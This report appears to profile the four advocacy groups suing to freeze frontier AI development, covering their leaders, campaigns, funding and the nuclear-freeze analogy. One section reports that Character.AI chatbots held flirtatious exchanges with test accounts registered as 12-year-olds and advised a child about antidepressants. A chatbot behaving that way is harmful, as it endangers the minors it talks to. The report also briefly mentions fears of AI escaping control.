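Character.AI didn't deny that these exchanges took place. Its head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, said he couldn't comment on the design of the tests because nobody had consulted the company before publication. He promised to adjust its controls if the findings called for it, and said the researchers had ignored that the chatbots were for entertainment, including fan fiction and role-play. A spokesperson called the word "grooming" a "harmful misnomer" because no second person was involved. Both responses appear in Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI is dangerous for teens, experts say* (2025), a repost of a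 Mashable article. The company also removed two of the celebrity chatbots.

The spokesperson had a point that "grooming" normally implies an abuser with a purpose, but a 12-year-old reads the same messages whether or not there is one. Ruoti's defence accounts for some of the flirting and swordplay, but it is less convincing for the advice about antidepressants, which a real child could have followed.

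The study is good evidence that Character.AI's protections for teenagers often failed, even when the child's age was in both the account and the conversation. The researchers published their full transcripts, so anyone can check how they classified each response.

It is much weaker evidence of how often real children ran into such material. The testers were adults looking for problems, and in some conversations they raised the sensitive subjects themselves. Connor, for example, proposed humiliating a transgender classmate and asked a chatbot to help plan it. The testers had their longer conversations with the most forthcoming chatbots, which may also have been the most likely to produce harmful responses. The report doesn't give the total number of responses, so readers can't tell whether 669 was a large share. The researchers tested only Character.AI's chatbots, so they couldn't say whether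 the company was worse than its competitors.

Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action concluded that Character.AI should be for verified adults only. They got part of what they wanted that autumn, when the company said it would ban under-18s from "open-ended" chats with its AI companions from 25 November, The Deep View reported. The study probably added to the pressure, but the company already faced lawsuits from parents, including the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself after heavy use of one of its chatbots.

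### OpenAI's ballot measure in California

The biggest argument about children and chatbots in early 2026 was over a proposed law in California, where voters can pass laws directly by ballot. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had been promoting competing measures, and in January they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would have required companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control and submit to independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children.

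Other child safety advocates thought OpenAI had got too good a deal. In a letter to state legislators on 4 February, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) objected that the measure's definition of "severe harms" covered physical injuries but not emotional distress. Only the state attorney general could have enforced the measure, so injured children and their parents could not have sued under it. It would also have barred class actions over harm to children from AI. John Bennett, one of the signers, pointed out that changing it later would have taken a two-thirds vote of the legislature, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Common Sense Media replied that it would still be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country.

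One of Bennett and colleagues' objections was that nobody would have been able to use the UCL, the law under which the four nonprofits sued in 2026, to challenge a violation of the act. The measure was about children's safety, so it might not have affected a case about hacking and human extinction. But it would have kept a group like Heat Initiative from using an obvious legal route against a chatbot company.

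Heat Initiative's position is unclear. It was not among the eight signers of the February letter, and it has made no known statement for or against the measure. On 12 February two other advocacy groups, Encode AI and Fairplay, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead (Fairplay, 2026). That apparently didn't settle the matter, because in March a coalition that included child safety advocates wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure fully. EPIC, a privacy group that signed, did not list the other signers in its announcement (EPIC, 2026), so Heat Initiative may or may not have signed.

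### Had Heat Initiative warned about catastrophic AI before?

The lawsuit appears to be Heat Initiative's first public action outside child safety. There is no known earlier statement by the group about AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, though it may have signed one of the many open letters on the subject. Its known work on AI before November 2026 was about sexual images of children and chatbots that talk to children.

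The study of Character.AI contains an argument that could be extended to support a freeze. Its introduction compares chatbots with social media, which millions of children were using before anyone fully understood the risks, and it recommends rigorous testing before a product reaches children. Someone who thinks companies should have to prove that a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old might well think they should have to do the same for a system that could hack a hospital.

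In 2025, though, Heat Initiative asked Character.AI to keep children off the platform while still allowing adults to use it. It didn't ask the company to stop improving its models. The order the plaintiffs now want, by contrast, would stop the defendants from building more capable systems but leave their existing chatbots on the market. The chatbots that alarmed the researchers in 2025 ran on models far weaker than those of November 2026, so a company could obey the freeze and still offer children a product with every fault the study found.

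## What is the Alliance for Secure AI, and who is Brendan Steinhauser?

The Alliance for Secure AI is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that campaigns for rules on advanced AI. It has focused on AI since launching in June 2025, whereas Public Citizen and Heat Initiative took up the issue after working on other causes. Its founder and chief executive is Brendan Steinhauser, a Texan who organised Tea Party protests and then ran Republican election campaigns. Several of his staff come from Democratic politics.

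Until November 2026, the Alliance took fairly moderate positions. It wanted safety tests, legal liability for AI companies and limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and it opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws. It was not known to have demanded a freeze on frontier AI.

### Name and staff

The Alliance is a 501(c)(3) charity whose legal name is Future Tech Insights Inc. The opening of the complaint doesn't explain that name, and there is no known public explanation for it. The group may have incorporated before settling on a public name, as new nonprofits sometimes do. Charity records list it as Future Tech Insights, so the legal name is useful for looking into its finances.

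The Alliance for Secure AI's *Meet the Team* page listed ten people in March 2026, including Steinhauser. Six worked in communications, making videos, dealing with the press or running social media. Two worked on policy and one ran operations. None was a technical AI researcher, so the group presumably depends on outside experts for its claims about what AI systems can do.

Four of the ten, including Steinhauser, had worked on the political right. Anang Mittal had been head of digital for the Speaker of the House and had also worked for Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate leader. Peyton Hornberger, the communications director, and Dylan Oliver, who ran social media, both came from Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth group.

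Another four had worked for Democrats. They included Stephanie Justice, the press secretary, who came from the Democratic National Committee, and Caleb Knapp, who had organised voter turnout for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Riki Parikh, the policy director, had worked for two Democratic senators and advised the secretary of homeland security. He had also worked in public affairs for Meta, which the Alliance is now suing.

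### Steinhauser's career

Steinhauser grew up in Flatonia, a small Texas town, and studied government at the University of Texas. He later earned a master's degree in statecraft and international affairs in Washington. He became director of federal and state campaigns at FreedomWorks, a group that promoted lower taxes and smaller government.

In that job he travelled to more than 40 states and organised local events that helped start the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against government spending. He was the lead organiser of the Taxpayer March on Washington on 12 September 2009. His biography calls it the largest protest by limited-government activists in American history. Estimates of the crowd varied enormously, but the march was a major event for the movement.

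In 2012, Steinhauser and his wife, Randan, founded Steinhauser Strategies, a public relations and political consulting firm. The next year Senator John Cornyn of Texas hired him to manage his 2014 re-election campaign. Cornyn was one of the Senate's Republican leaders, and many Tea Party activists wanted to replace senators like him with more conservative ones. Hiring a Tea Party organiser gave Cornyn a link to those activists, and he won comfortably. Steinhauser also ran campaigns for two Republican congressmen from Texas, Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul.

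In *Shifting the Narrative*, a promotional profile in International Business Times from mid-2025, Steinhauser gave a general reason for moving from Republican campaigns to AI. He said companies were selling AI as "a miracle cure for business, productivity, and even human happiness", while very few people asked what the public might be giving up or what risks it was taking. His biography doesn't explain the move. It mentions that he sits on the board of the AI Policy Institute, a group known for its opinion polls on AI, but not when he joined.

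### The conservative case for limits on AI

Steinhauser's fullest known appeal to conservatives is *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, published in June 2025 by Townhall, a conservative opinion site. He granted that the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI could bring the business growth and jobs that conservatives want, but he also gave them several reasons to worry.

The first was distrust of the companies. Steinhauser described Silicon Valley as left-leaning and accused it of censoring social media and search results and colluding with the Biden administration. He argued that nobody should hand Google, Meta or OpenAI "a blank check" and that their work on advanced AI needed safeguards. He also reminded conservative commentators how they felt platforms had treated them during the pandemic. AI would give the companies even more wealth and power, so conservatives who already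 thought the companies had abused their power had a reason to want oversight.

He also appealed to fear of the government, warning of "Big Tech and Big Government working together" to track people, punish bad behaviour and silence dissent. He compared this to the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, which became public in 2013, and said AGI could make such spying far worse.

His third argument was about national security. Invoking Ronald Reagan's struggle with Soviet communism, he wrote that China, rogue states or terrorists could use AI to create a new bioweapon, take over power and water systems or launch unprecedented cyberattacks. He also mentioned job losses, particularly for young people starting their careers.

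In nearly all of these scenarios, executives, officials, foreign governments or terrorists misuse AI. Steinhauser refers to a "threat to humanity", but he doesn't discuss AI systems that escape their developers' control, which is the main danger in the lawsuit. That may have been sensible, because his conservative audience already distrusted most of the people he named. But these scenarios give less support to a freeze. Companies might guard against terrorists, for example, by checking users and securing their models better, and they could do both while continuing to build stronger models.

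Steinhauser also doesn't address a difficulty with the surveillance argument, which is that a conservative who fears what the government would do with AI might not want the government to have more power over AI companies. The Alliance for Secure AI's early 2026 platform, *Our Priorities*, partly answers this by calling for clearer product liability rules, which would make companies responsible for harm they could have foreseen. People who had been harmed could enforce these rules in court without waiting for a federal agency. But the platform also calls for baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after release, which someone would have to write and enforce.

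### The Alliance and the Trump administration

In the Townhall article, Steinhauser asked Republicans to regulate AI without asking them to oppose President Trump. The article mentions Reagan and Biden but not Trump. Steinhauser told conservatives that they had "a responsibility to act while in power" and listed prominent figures on the right who already shared his concerns, including Senators Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson.

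That was difficult to keep up because Trump favoured self-regulation, although Swenson notes that he has also expressed openness to more guardrails. The Alliance opposed an important part of his AI policy, the December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. Hornberger had already criticised government use of AI in a July 2025 newspaper article about surveillance and Palantir, a data analysis company with large federal contracts.

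Like Trump's allies, the Alliance cites competition with China to support its position. It has said that China could use American technology for cyberattacks, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. These controls would slow China's developers without slowing American ones.

A freeze on five American companies would do the opposite. Steinhauser suggested one possible answer in September 2026, when he called for an agreement between the United States and China on AI governance. If both countries accepted limits and could verify each other's compliance, American restraint would no longer give China an advantage. The proposal was quite different from his warnings about the Chinese Communist Party the year before, though not necessarily inconsistent with them, since Reagan, his model, signed an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union.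 But the United States and China had no such agreement on AI when the Alliance sued.

It's hard to find Republicans or AI companies who criticised the Alliance by name before the lawsuit. Its clearest dispute with a company was over OpenAI's conduct towards other nonprofits. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several groups that had criticised it, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. The Alliance criticised the subpoenas that October.

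### Advertising, press work and a count of lost jobs

The Alliance introduced itself on 30 June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign in the Washington area. It made one advertisement for conservatives, to run on Fox News and Newsmax, and one for liberals, aimed at CNN and MSNBC viewers. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) described both.

In the conservative version, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asks Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk replies, "Likely 20 percent." Bannon then warns that when tech companies talk about productivity, they mean eliminating human workers. In the liberal version, the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein predicts that AI will disrupt labour markets more than anything before it, and Senator Bernie Sanders says that people's current jobs won't exist in 10 or 15 years.

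Both audiences therefore heard about jobs, but in The Hill's description only conservatives heard about extinction. Cruz was an odd choice because he was leading the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI, but this also made his question to Musk useful to the Alliance, since it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of the industry. There is no known evidence of how many people the campaign persuaded. The budget was modest for television advertising, and the choice of Washington suggests that the Alliance mainly wanted to reach politicians and their staff.

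Much of its other work has also been publicity. Steinhauser has written for the Washington Examiner, another conservative outlet (his author page is Washington Examiner's *Brendan Steinhauser*). Parikh discussed the Genesis Mission, a White House project on AI and science, in a 17-minute slot on a St. Louis talk radio programme in December 2025 (NewsTalkSTL's *Riki Parikh*, 2025). The group also publishes *The Alliance AI Brief*, a weekly newsletter for policymakers and their staff. It is not known to have run any opinion polls of its own.

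In March 2026 the Alliance launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts jobs eliminated with AI "cited as a contributing factor". By April the total had passed 127,000, according to *Alliance for Secure AI*, an online encyclopedia entry. A figure for June was slightly lower, at more than 125,000, perhaps because the Alliance corrected some entries or someone rounded the number down.

JobLoss.ai is a useful record of the job cuts that people have linked to AI, but its total doesn't measure how many jobs AI has actually replaced or how much it has changed employment overall. An employer may blame AI for redundancies caused by weak sales, because investing in AI sounds better to shareholders. Another may replace workers with AI and never mention it. The total also leaves out jobs that companies would otherwise have created, including the entry-level posts that worry Steinhauser. For scale, American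 employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

### The campaign for state AI laws

The Alliance's main legislative cause, like Public Citizen's, has been protecting the states' power to regulate AI. It opposed the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but its advertisements began only one day before the Senate rejected the ban on 1 July 2025, so they probably made little difference. Steinhauser didn't mention the ban in his Townhall article, published ten days before the vote. He only asked conservatives to act everywhere "from Capitol Hill to governors' mansions".

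The Alliance was probably better placed than Public Citizen to make this case to Republicans. Many conservatives believe states should be able to govern themselves, and some of the boldest AI proposals have come from Republican states. In June 2026 the Alliance praised AI safety measures that Florida was considering under DeSantis, whom Steinhauser had listed as an ally the year before.

That same month, members of the House released a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws. The Alliance responded by asking Congress for a federal "floor", meaning national minimum rules that states could go beyond. Under a floor, companies could face different rules in different states, which supporters of preemption want to prevent. In August, Parikh was still calling for stronger guardrails in the states.

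By the time of the lawsuit, Congress had neither set minimum federal standards for AI nor broadly preempted state AI laws. So many organisations were involved in these fights that it's difficult to credit the Alliance with any particular outcome.

### Had the Alliance called for a freeze before?

The Alliance is not known to have called for a pause or freeze before 12 November 2026. In mid-2025, International Business Times reported that the group was "not calling for a halt to AI innovation". It wanted companies to develop safety frameworks first, particularly through alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and mechanistic interpretability (studying how models work internally). Steinhauser said in the same profile that "innovation and security must go hand in hand".

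The profile is weak evidence on some points. For instance, it says a Pew survey found that 52% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, but Pew had asked whether people felt more concerned than excited about AI. Still, the statement about not seeking a halt fits the Alliance's own platform. In early 2026 the group said it wanted to "ensure the United States leads in developing both cutting-edge AI" and methods for proving that such systems work as promised. The order it now seeks would work against the first aim.

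In 2025, Steinhauser had nevertheless accepted much of the reasoning behind a freeze. If people were going to build something more intelligent than themselves, he told International Business Times, "we better be sure we can keep it aligned with human values". He added, "And right now, we don't know that we can." Someone who believes both statements has a good reason to stop until we know we can keep such a system aligned. The alternative is to keep building and hope safety research catches up, which is roughly what the Alliance's earlier policies allowed.

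The research had not caught up by November 2026. Hetzscholdt, though sceptical of the freeze, agrees that neither alignment research nor mechanistic interpretability has fully explained how frontier models behave. The attack on Hugging Face that summer was further evidence of the problem. Steinhauser could therefore have changed his mind about the remedy without changing his view of the problem. A freeze may still not be the right remedy, because mandatory testing or tighter containment might reduce the danger with fewer drawbacks. The Alliance had been asking for mandatory testing only months earlier, and Congress had not yet tried it.

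## What is Irreplaceable, the first-named plaintiff?

Irreplaceable is an advocacy group that wants to build a mass movement for federal rules on AI. It launched in August 2026, about three months before the lawsuit, and is the youngest of the four groups by more than a year. Its name comes first on the complaint, though the order of plaintiffs has no legal significance. Before the lawsuit, it had done more than the other three to promote a freeze. In October it organised protests around the country under the slogan "Freeze AI Now".

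### Founders and leaders

Irreplaceable's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, comes from the climate movement. He co-founded 350.org, named for 350 parts per million, the level of carbon dioxide in the air that its founders considered safe. He later worked for the American Civil Liberties Union and for Climate United, a nonprofit that finances clean energy, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026), a listing for an event he held in New York that September.

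350.org specialised in getting local groups to hold their own protests on the same day around one simple demand. In October 2009 it inspired more than 5,000 events in 181 countries. Irreplaceable used the same method in 2026, on a much smaller scale.

*Freeze AI Now* (2026), a report by San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, describes Irreplaceable's founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. It's unclear who the civil rights and union leaders are. The only person known to call himself a founder is Alexander McCoy, a political strategist and Marine Corps veteran who used to organise for the veterans' group Common Defense.

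On his website, McCoy counts Trump's first impeachment and the end of the war in Afghanistan among the campaigns he has won. Both had much bigger causes. The House impeached Trump in 2019 after a whistleblower reported his dealings with Ukraine, and Trump had agreed with the Taliban to leave Afghanistan before President Biden took office. But McCoy seems to have had some access to the White House. He quotes a passage from *The Atlantic* in which a White House speechwriter calls him the day before Biden's speech on Afghanistan in April 2021. McCoy began working on AI in 2023, when he advised Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the technology committee of the New York State Senate.

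### The link to Humans First

McCoy describes Irreplaceable as the successor to Humans First, a group that tried to unite left and right against the AI companies and whose work with the left he led. An organiser told Spitfire News that Humans First was incubated by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, before becoming independent.

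Humans First held at least nine town halls in March 2026, including one in a New York church that drew more than 50 people. It wanted politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from their largest investors. Its organisers talked about everyday problems such as surveillance and also warned that AI could kill everyone, and Irreplaceable still raises both kinds of concern.

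The group's conservatives included Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's podcast, and Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump. Kremer later became the group's chair and promoted simultaneous protests against data centres in more than a dozen cities. In *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien accused Humans First of only posing as conservative. He pointed out that one organiser had worked for the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and that another had tried to turn out voters for Kamala Harris.

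He was right that the group depended heavily on the left. Spitfire News reported that all three organisers who spoke in New York had backgrounds in left-wing organising. But Kremer and Allen had long records in pro-Trump politics, so they weren't pretending to be conservatives. Spitfire News had the opposite worry, that progressives were helping to pass laws that Trump and Ron DeSantis would enforce.

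Neither Kremer nor Allen is known to have joined Irreplaceable, and it's unclear whether Humans First has closed. Irreplaceable's known leaders come from progressive campaigns, as do most of the groups it works with. It collects donations through ActBlue, a platform for Democratic candidates and progressive causes. McCoy's "successor" therefore seems to draw mostly on the left half of the alliance.

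### Irreplaceable and its Education Fund

The plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, which Irreplaceable doesn't mention on its home page. No known public source explains how the two are related, but the names suggest the common pairing of a 501(c)(4) with a 501(c)(3) "education fund".

Irreplaceable's sign-up form tells people to expect "voter contact", and its plan offers politicians the movement's support if they endorse its demands. A charity can't back candidates, so the group that published the plan is probably a 501(c)(4). If so, the plaintiff is a separate charity, Irreplaceable Education Fund, unlike Public Citizen, which is suing as a 501(c)(4).

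The Education Fund might also be older than it looks. Humans First had applied for 501(c)(3) status by March, so the fund could be the same charity under a new name, though no known public record confirms this. Its age could matter in court, because an organisation that began in August would have had little planned work to divert resources from.

### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable makes three demands, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown. "A say" means that ordinary Americans should decide how and where companies and others use AI. "A stake" means an economy that works for everyone, not only AI companies and their executives. "A slowdown" means stopping anyone from building AI that poses "existential risks" to people or the planet.

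The first two are statements of principle that could support many different policies. The third is more definite, but "slowdown" is an odd name for it. It would ban one kind of AI, which Irreplaceable's careers form specifies as superintelligence, and would not limit how fast companies develop the rest. A company could accept that demand and still release a stronger model every few months, as long as it argued that none of them was dangerous enough to fall under the ban.

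The lawsuit would close that gap. The proposed order sets the limit at the best system each company had on 12 November, so a judge wouldn't have to decide whether the next one posed an existential risk. But the order would do little to give people a say or a stake. Employers could still use existing models to replace or monitor workers, and the decision to halt development would come from a court.

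Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out how the group hoped to win when it launched:

| Year | Goal | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Build a base | Turn anger about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and harm to children into political power |
| 2027 | Form a coalition | Agree on a federal agenda with labour, consumer, child safety and climate groups |
| 2028 | Make AI an election issue | Press every politician to endorse the three demands |
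| 2029 | Win legislation | Push a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days |
| 2030 | Get binding rules | Have regulations on the books by 1 January, including a legal barrier to AI that endangers humanity |

The plan doesn't mention a lawsuit. It relies on Congress and assumes that not much will happen until Trump leaves office. That may well be realistic, but it leaves very little time. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, so Congress would have to pass a law and agencies would have to write the rules in under a year. Agencies often need longer than that for a single major regulation.

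According to the plan, members of Congress who side with the companies can expect "hundreds of angry people at every town hall". Tea Party activists confronted Democrats in the same way in 2009, when Brendan Steinhauser, now head of the Alliance for Secure AI, was helping to organise them.

A plan that ends in 2030, after three years of coalition building, is also hard to reconcile with Irreplaceable's warning that companies might build something that kills everyone within a few years. The group seems to have become more impatient in September 2026. Hill Heat's listing for Aroneanu's event on the 23rd still mentioned a discussion of policy "on a 2029 horizon", but that autumn Irreplaceable was also collecting signatures for an immediate freeze.

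The warnings that AI researchers and executives made early that month probably contributed to it. Irreplaceable's web page for its October protests, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quoted statements that seven people made between 3 and 14 September. Five were current or former staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, including both chief executives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down".

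These statements from people inside the AI industry show that activists aren't the only ones who fear extinction. They support the slogan at the top of the page less strongly, because Gao and Dario Amodei both asked for a slower pace, and a company could slow down while still building stronger models.

Irreplaceable's side sued in November to get from a judge in months what the plan had hoped to get from Congress in more than three years. The suit also brought in a consumer group and a child safety group, two of the kinds of ally the plan had scheduled for 2027.

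### The walkout of 20 October 2026

The National Walkout to Freeze AI took place on a Tuesday, two weeks before the midterm elections. Irreplaceable asked students and workers to leave class or work and join a local protest. According to KQED, they demanded a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits on it.

Irreplaceable listed 18 partner organisations at first and 22 in a later version of the page. Most were established progressive groups, such as the Women's March, Voters of Tomorrow and the Sunrise Movement. National Nurses United appears to have been the only national labour union among them. Public Citizen was on both lists, so it had publicly joined a campaign for a freeze at least three weeks before it sued. Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI were on neither.

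A few partners worked specifically on AI, including Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control. Jon Warnow, who co-founded 350.org with Aroneanu, became executive director of Humans in Control on 10 August, the month Irreplaceable launched. Humans in Control (2026) describes itself as cross-partisan and also hopes to make AI an issue in the 2028 election. It ultimately wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control.

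KQED reported protests across 50 cities and college campuses. The later version of Irreplaceable's page listed only 22 sites, 19 of them campuses, in 12 states and Washington, D.C. Irreplaceable was still inviting people to host more, so the number could easily have grown before the protests took place.

Turnout was small where reporters gave a figure. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the rally. Some of their signs were about tech companies' power ("We Didn't Elect Big Tech") and others were about data centres' water use. The walkout at the State University of New York's Purchase campus drew dozens of students, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

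Boston may have had a bigger crowd. Two days beforehand, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard and at least five other universities and colleges to meet outside the Massachusetts State House. There is no known count of how many took part in Boston or nationwide.

If 50 sites each drew between 25 and 100 people, the national total would have been between 1,250 and 5,000. This is a rough guess because it extrapolates from two places to 50. The turnout was a respectable start for a group about two months old, but it doesn't show that Irreplaceable had turned the widespread unease about AI found in opinion polls into a mass movement.

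### The nuclear freeze of the 1980s

Irreplaceable took its slogan and much of its inspiration from the campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race. On the walkout page, it says that experts called the idea naive, a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". It adds, "They walked out in 1982", but the Central Park protest was a march on a Saturday, not a walkout.

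The campaign began in 1980 with a four-page paper by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst who was studying for a doctorate at MIT. She called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Both sides could have kept the weapons they already had. Forsberg thought most people stayed away from campaigns about particular weapons because the arguments were technical and the proposals one-sided. She predicted that a simple halt by both countries "would attract overwhelming popular support".

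The nuclear freeze movement grew quickly, according to *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) in *The Nation*. In 1980, Randy Kehler and other peace activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in places that also voted for Ronald Reagan. Similar measures then passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. The Central Park march was the largest protest in the country's history at the time.

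Reagan unintentionally helped the campaign. One of his defence officials said the country could recover from all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". Remarks like this frightened people who had never joined a peace march. The movement came to include retired admirals, labour unions, celebrities and advocates of a balanced budget. Lovely cites the historian Henry Maar, who considers religious groups the movement's most important supporters and calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone".

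Lovely wants activists to copy this campaign on AI, and he was Aroneanu's guest at the New York event two days before his essay appeared, so he isn't a neutral observer. The facts about the movement's growth are well established, but its effect on policy is much harder to judge.

The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Neither superpower ever adopted Forsberg's proposal. The year after the march was one of the most dangerous of the Cold War. The United States began putting new missiles in Europe, and some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack. But in 1987, five years after the Central Park march, the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, which went further than a freeze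 would have.

Historians disagree about how much of this the movement caused. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the world disarmament movement, gives it much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control. The political scientist Beth Fischer instead emphasises Reagan's alarm at how close the two countries had come to war in 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, clearly mattered too. The movement probably made arms control more attractive to politicians, but a march of a million people doesn't by itself explain why the danger passed.

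### Does the comparison with AI work?

The two campaigns have a similar appeal. "Stop here" is easier to understand than a list of safety tests, and nobody has to give up what they already have. The order sought in the lawsuit, for example, would let companies keep their current models. Both campaigns have also recruited people by quoting the other side. Hubinger and Gao were far more worried than the Reagan official who talked about shovels, but campaigners can quote them just as effectively.

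The comparison is weakest on the point Forsberg thought essential, which was that the freeze would bind both rivals. The lawsuit would bind five American companies and no Chinese ones, and the Boston organisers demanded a "national" freeze. Many people who would accept a mutual halt might reject one that applied only to their own country. The agreement Humans in Control wants is closer to Forsberg's idea.

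An agreement on AI would also be harder to check. In the 1980s satellites could count missile silos, and instruments could detect most underground nuclear tests from far away. Satellites can find a large data centre, but their images don't show whether the computers inside are training a stronger model or answering customers' questions. If governments let them in, inspectors might be able to find out.

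Reagan objected that a nuclear freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, particularly in Europe, and the proposed order has a similar problem. It would hold each company to the level of its own best system, so a company that was behind on 12 November would have to stay behind. A single limit for all five would avoid this, but it would let the weaker companies keep building more capable models.

Irreplaceable also has a much narrower coalition than the nuclear freeze did. None of its 22 walkout partners was obviously a religious organisation, and few, if any, were conservative. However, the group plans to bring in faith leaders in 2027 and is now suing alongside an organisation led by a Republican. The nuclear campaign won over Reagan voters within months of Forsberg's paper, while Irreplaceable has no comparable election result.

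AI campaigners can sue the private companies that build frontier AI without first winning an election. Forsberg hardly had that option, because governments owned the nuclear weapons and American judges are very reluctant to interfere in defence policy.

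## Who pays for the four groups?

Public Citizen is the only plaintiff whose finances are well documented. Two foundations set up by British billionaires helped launch Heat Initiative in 2023, but its other donors are unknown. The donors to the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable are not publicly known, and neither is who is paying for the lawsuit.

| Organisation | Tax category | Latest known Form 990 | Income | Spending | Largest known donors | Not public |
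|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen, Inc. | 501(c)(4) | 2025 | $5.7 million (year to September 2023) | About $8.3 million (2024) | Democracy Fund Voice; Sheila, Dave and Sherry Gold Foundation; Open Society Action Fund | Most individual donors |
| Public Citizen Foundation (not a plaintiff) | 501(c)(3) | 2024, plus audited accounts for 2025 | $26.7 million (year to September 2025) | $17.8 million (same year) | A few foundations, through their own records | Most individual donors |
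| Heat Initiative | Unclear | None of its own | $2 million at launch (2023) | Unknown | Children's Investment Fund Foundation; Oak Foundation | Other donors; current budget |
| Alliance for Secure AI | 501(c)(3) | None | Unknown | Unknown | None | Donors and budget |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund | Probably 501(c)(3) | None; first probably due in 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | None | Donors and budget |

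### Public Citizen's donors

The plaintiff, Public Citizen, Inc., is much smaller than its sister charity. Its income in the year to September 2023 was $5.7 million, nearly all from gifts and grants, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. Impala's *Public Citizen Inc* puts its 2024 operating budget at about $8.3 million.

Grantable's *Public Citizen Inc*, which compiles grants from tax returns, lists $9.9 million from 84 funders between 2019 and 2025. Democracy Fund Voice gave the most, $2.25 million. The Gold foundation gave $1.52 million, and Open Society Action Fund, part of George Soros's network, gave $1.4 million. Most of the money came between 2020 and 2024, or about $2 million a year. If Grantable's list is fairly complete, foundations and other nonprofits probably provide about a third of Public Citizen's income, and individuals provide most of the rest.

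The charity, Public Citizen Foundation, is richer. Its *Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 show year-end net assets of $40.7 million, with $15.2 million in contributions, $8.1 million in grants and $2.5 million from investments during the year. Contributions had doubled from $7.5 million the year before. The foundation doesn't explain the increase, which could have come from a few large bequests or from donors alarmed by Trump's return to office.

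Public Citizen says in the *Annual Report* on its website, "We do not accept corporate or government money." The public figures are consistent with this but can't prove it. None of the 25 largest funders on Grantable's list is a company or a company's foundation, but companies don't file Form 990s, so a gift directly from a company would not appear in a database built from them. CharityWatch, which rates charities, puts the foundation's government funding in its lowest band, "0% to 24%", which could mean no money or a lot of it.

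The foundation also received $211,000 in court awards, which the losing side in a lawsuit normally pays. That side can be a company or a government agency. The Treasury also pays the foundation interest on the $18.2 million it holds in US government securities. The awards and interest aren't donations, and they don't give a company or agency any obvious influence over the foundation.

The rule against corporate money doesn't exclude money from technology fortunes. eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up Democracy Fund Voice and the Luminate Foundation, which together gave the plaintiff about $2.55 million, roughly a quarter of the grants Grantable found. The Hewlett Foundation, which a Hewlett-Packard co-founder created, gave the charity $200,000 in June 2024 (Hewlett Foundation's *Public Citizen Foundation*). Omidyar and the Hewlett family don't run any of the defendants, and money from a founder's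 personal fortune is not the same as money from the company.

No known grant to either organisation is specifically for AI. The 30 most recent grants on Grantable's list went to general support or to causes such as protecting democracy, energy policy and voter registration. The foundation's donors set aside money for its energy programme, its Texas office, health research and several other purposes, but it has no separate fund for AI. In 2024–25 its largest programme was energy, at $4.1 million, and its Litigation Group spent $2.3 million.

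Some donors may still care about Public Citizen's AI work. The Hewlett grant was for general operating support, so the foundation could have spent it on AI. Donors also earmarked money for "public information and education", a category broad enough to cover reports on chatbots. The latest accounts end in September 2025, a year before Public Citizen began asking for a freeze, so a donor who gave because of that change wouldn't appear in these records.

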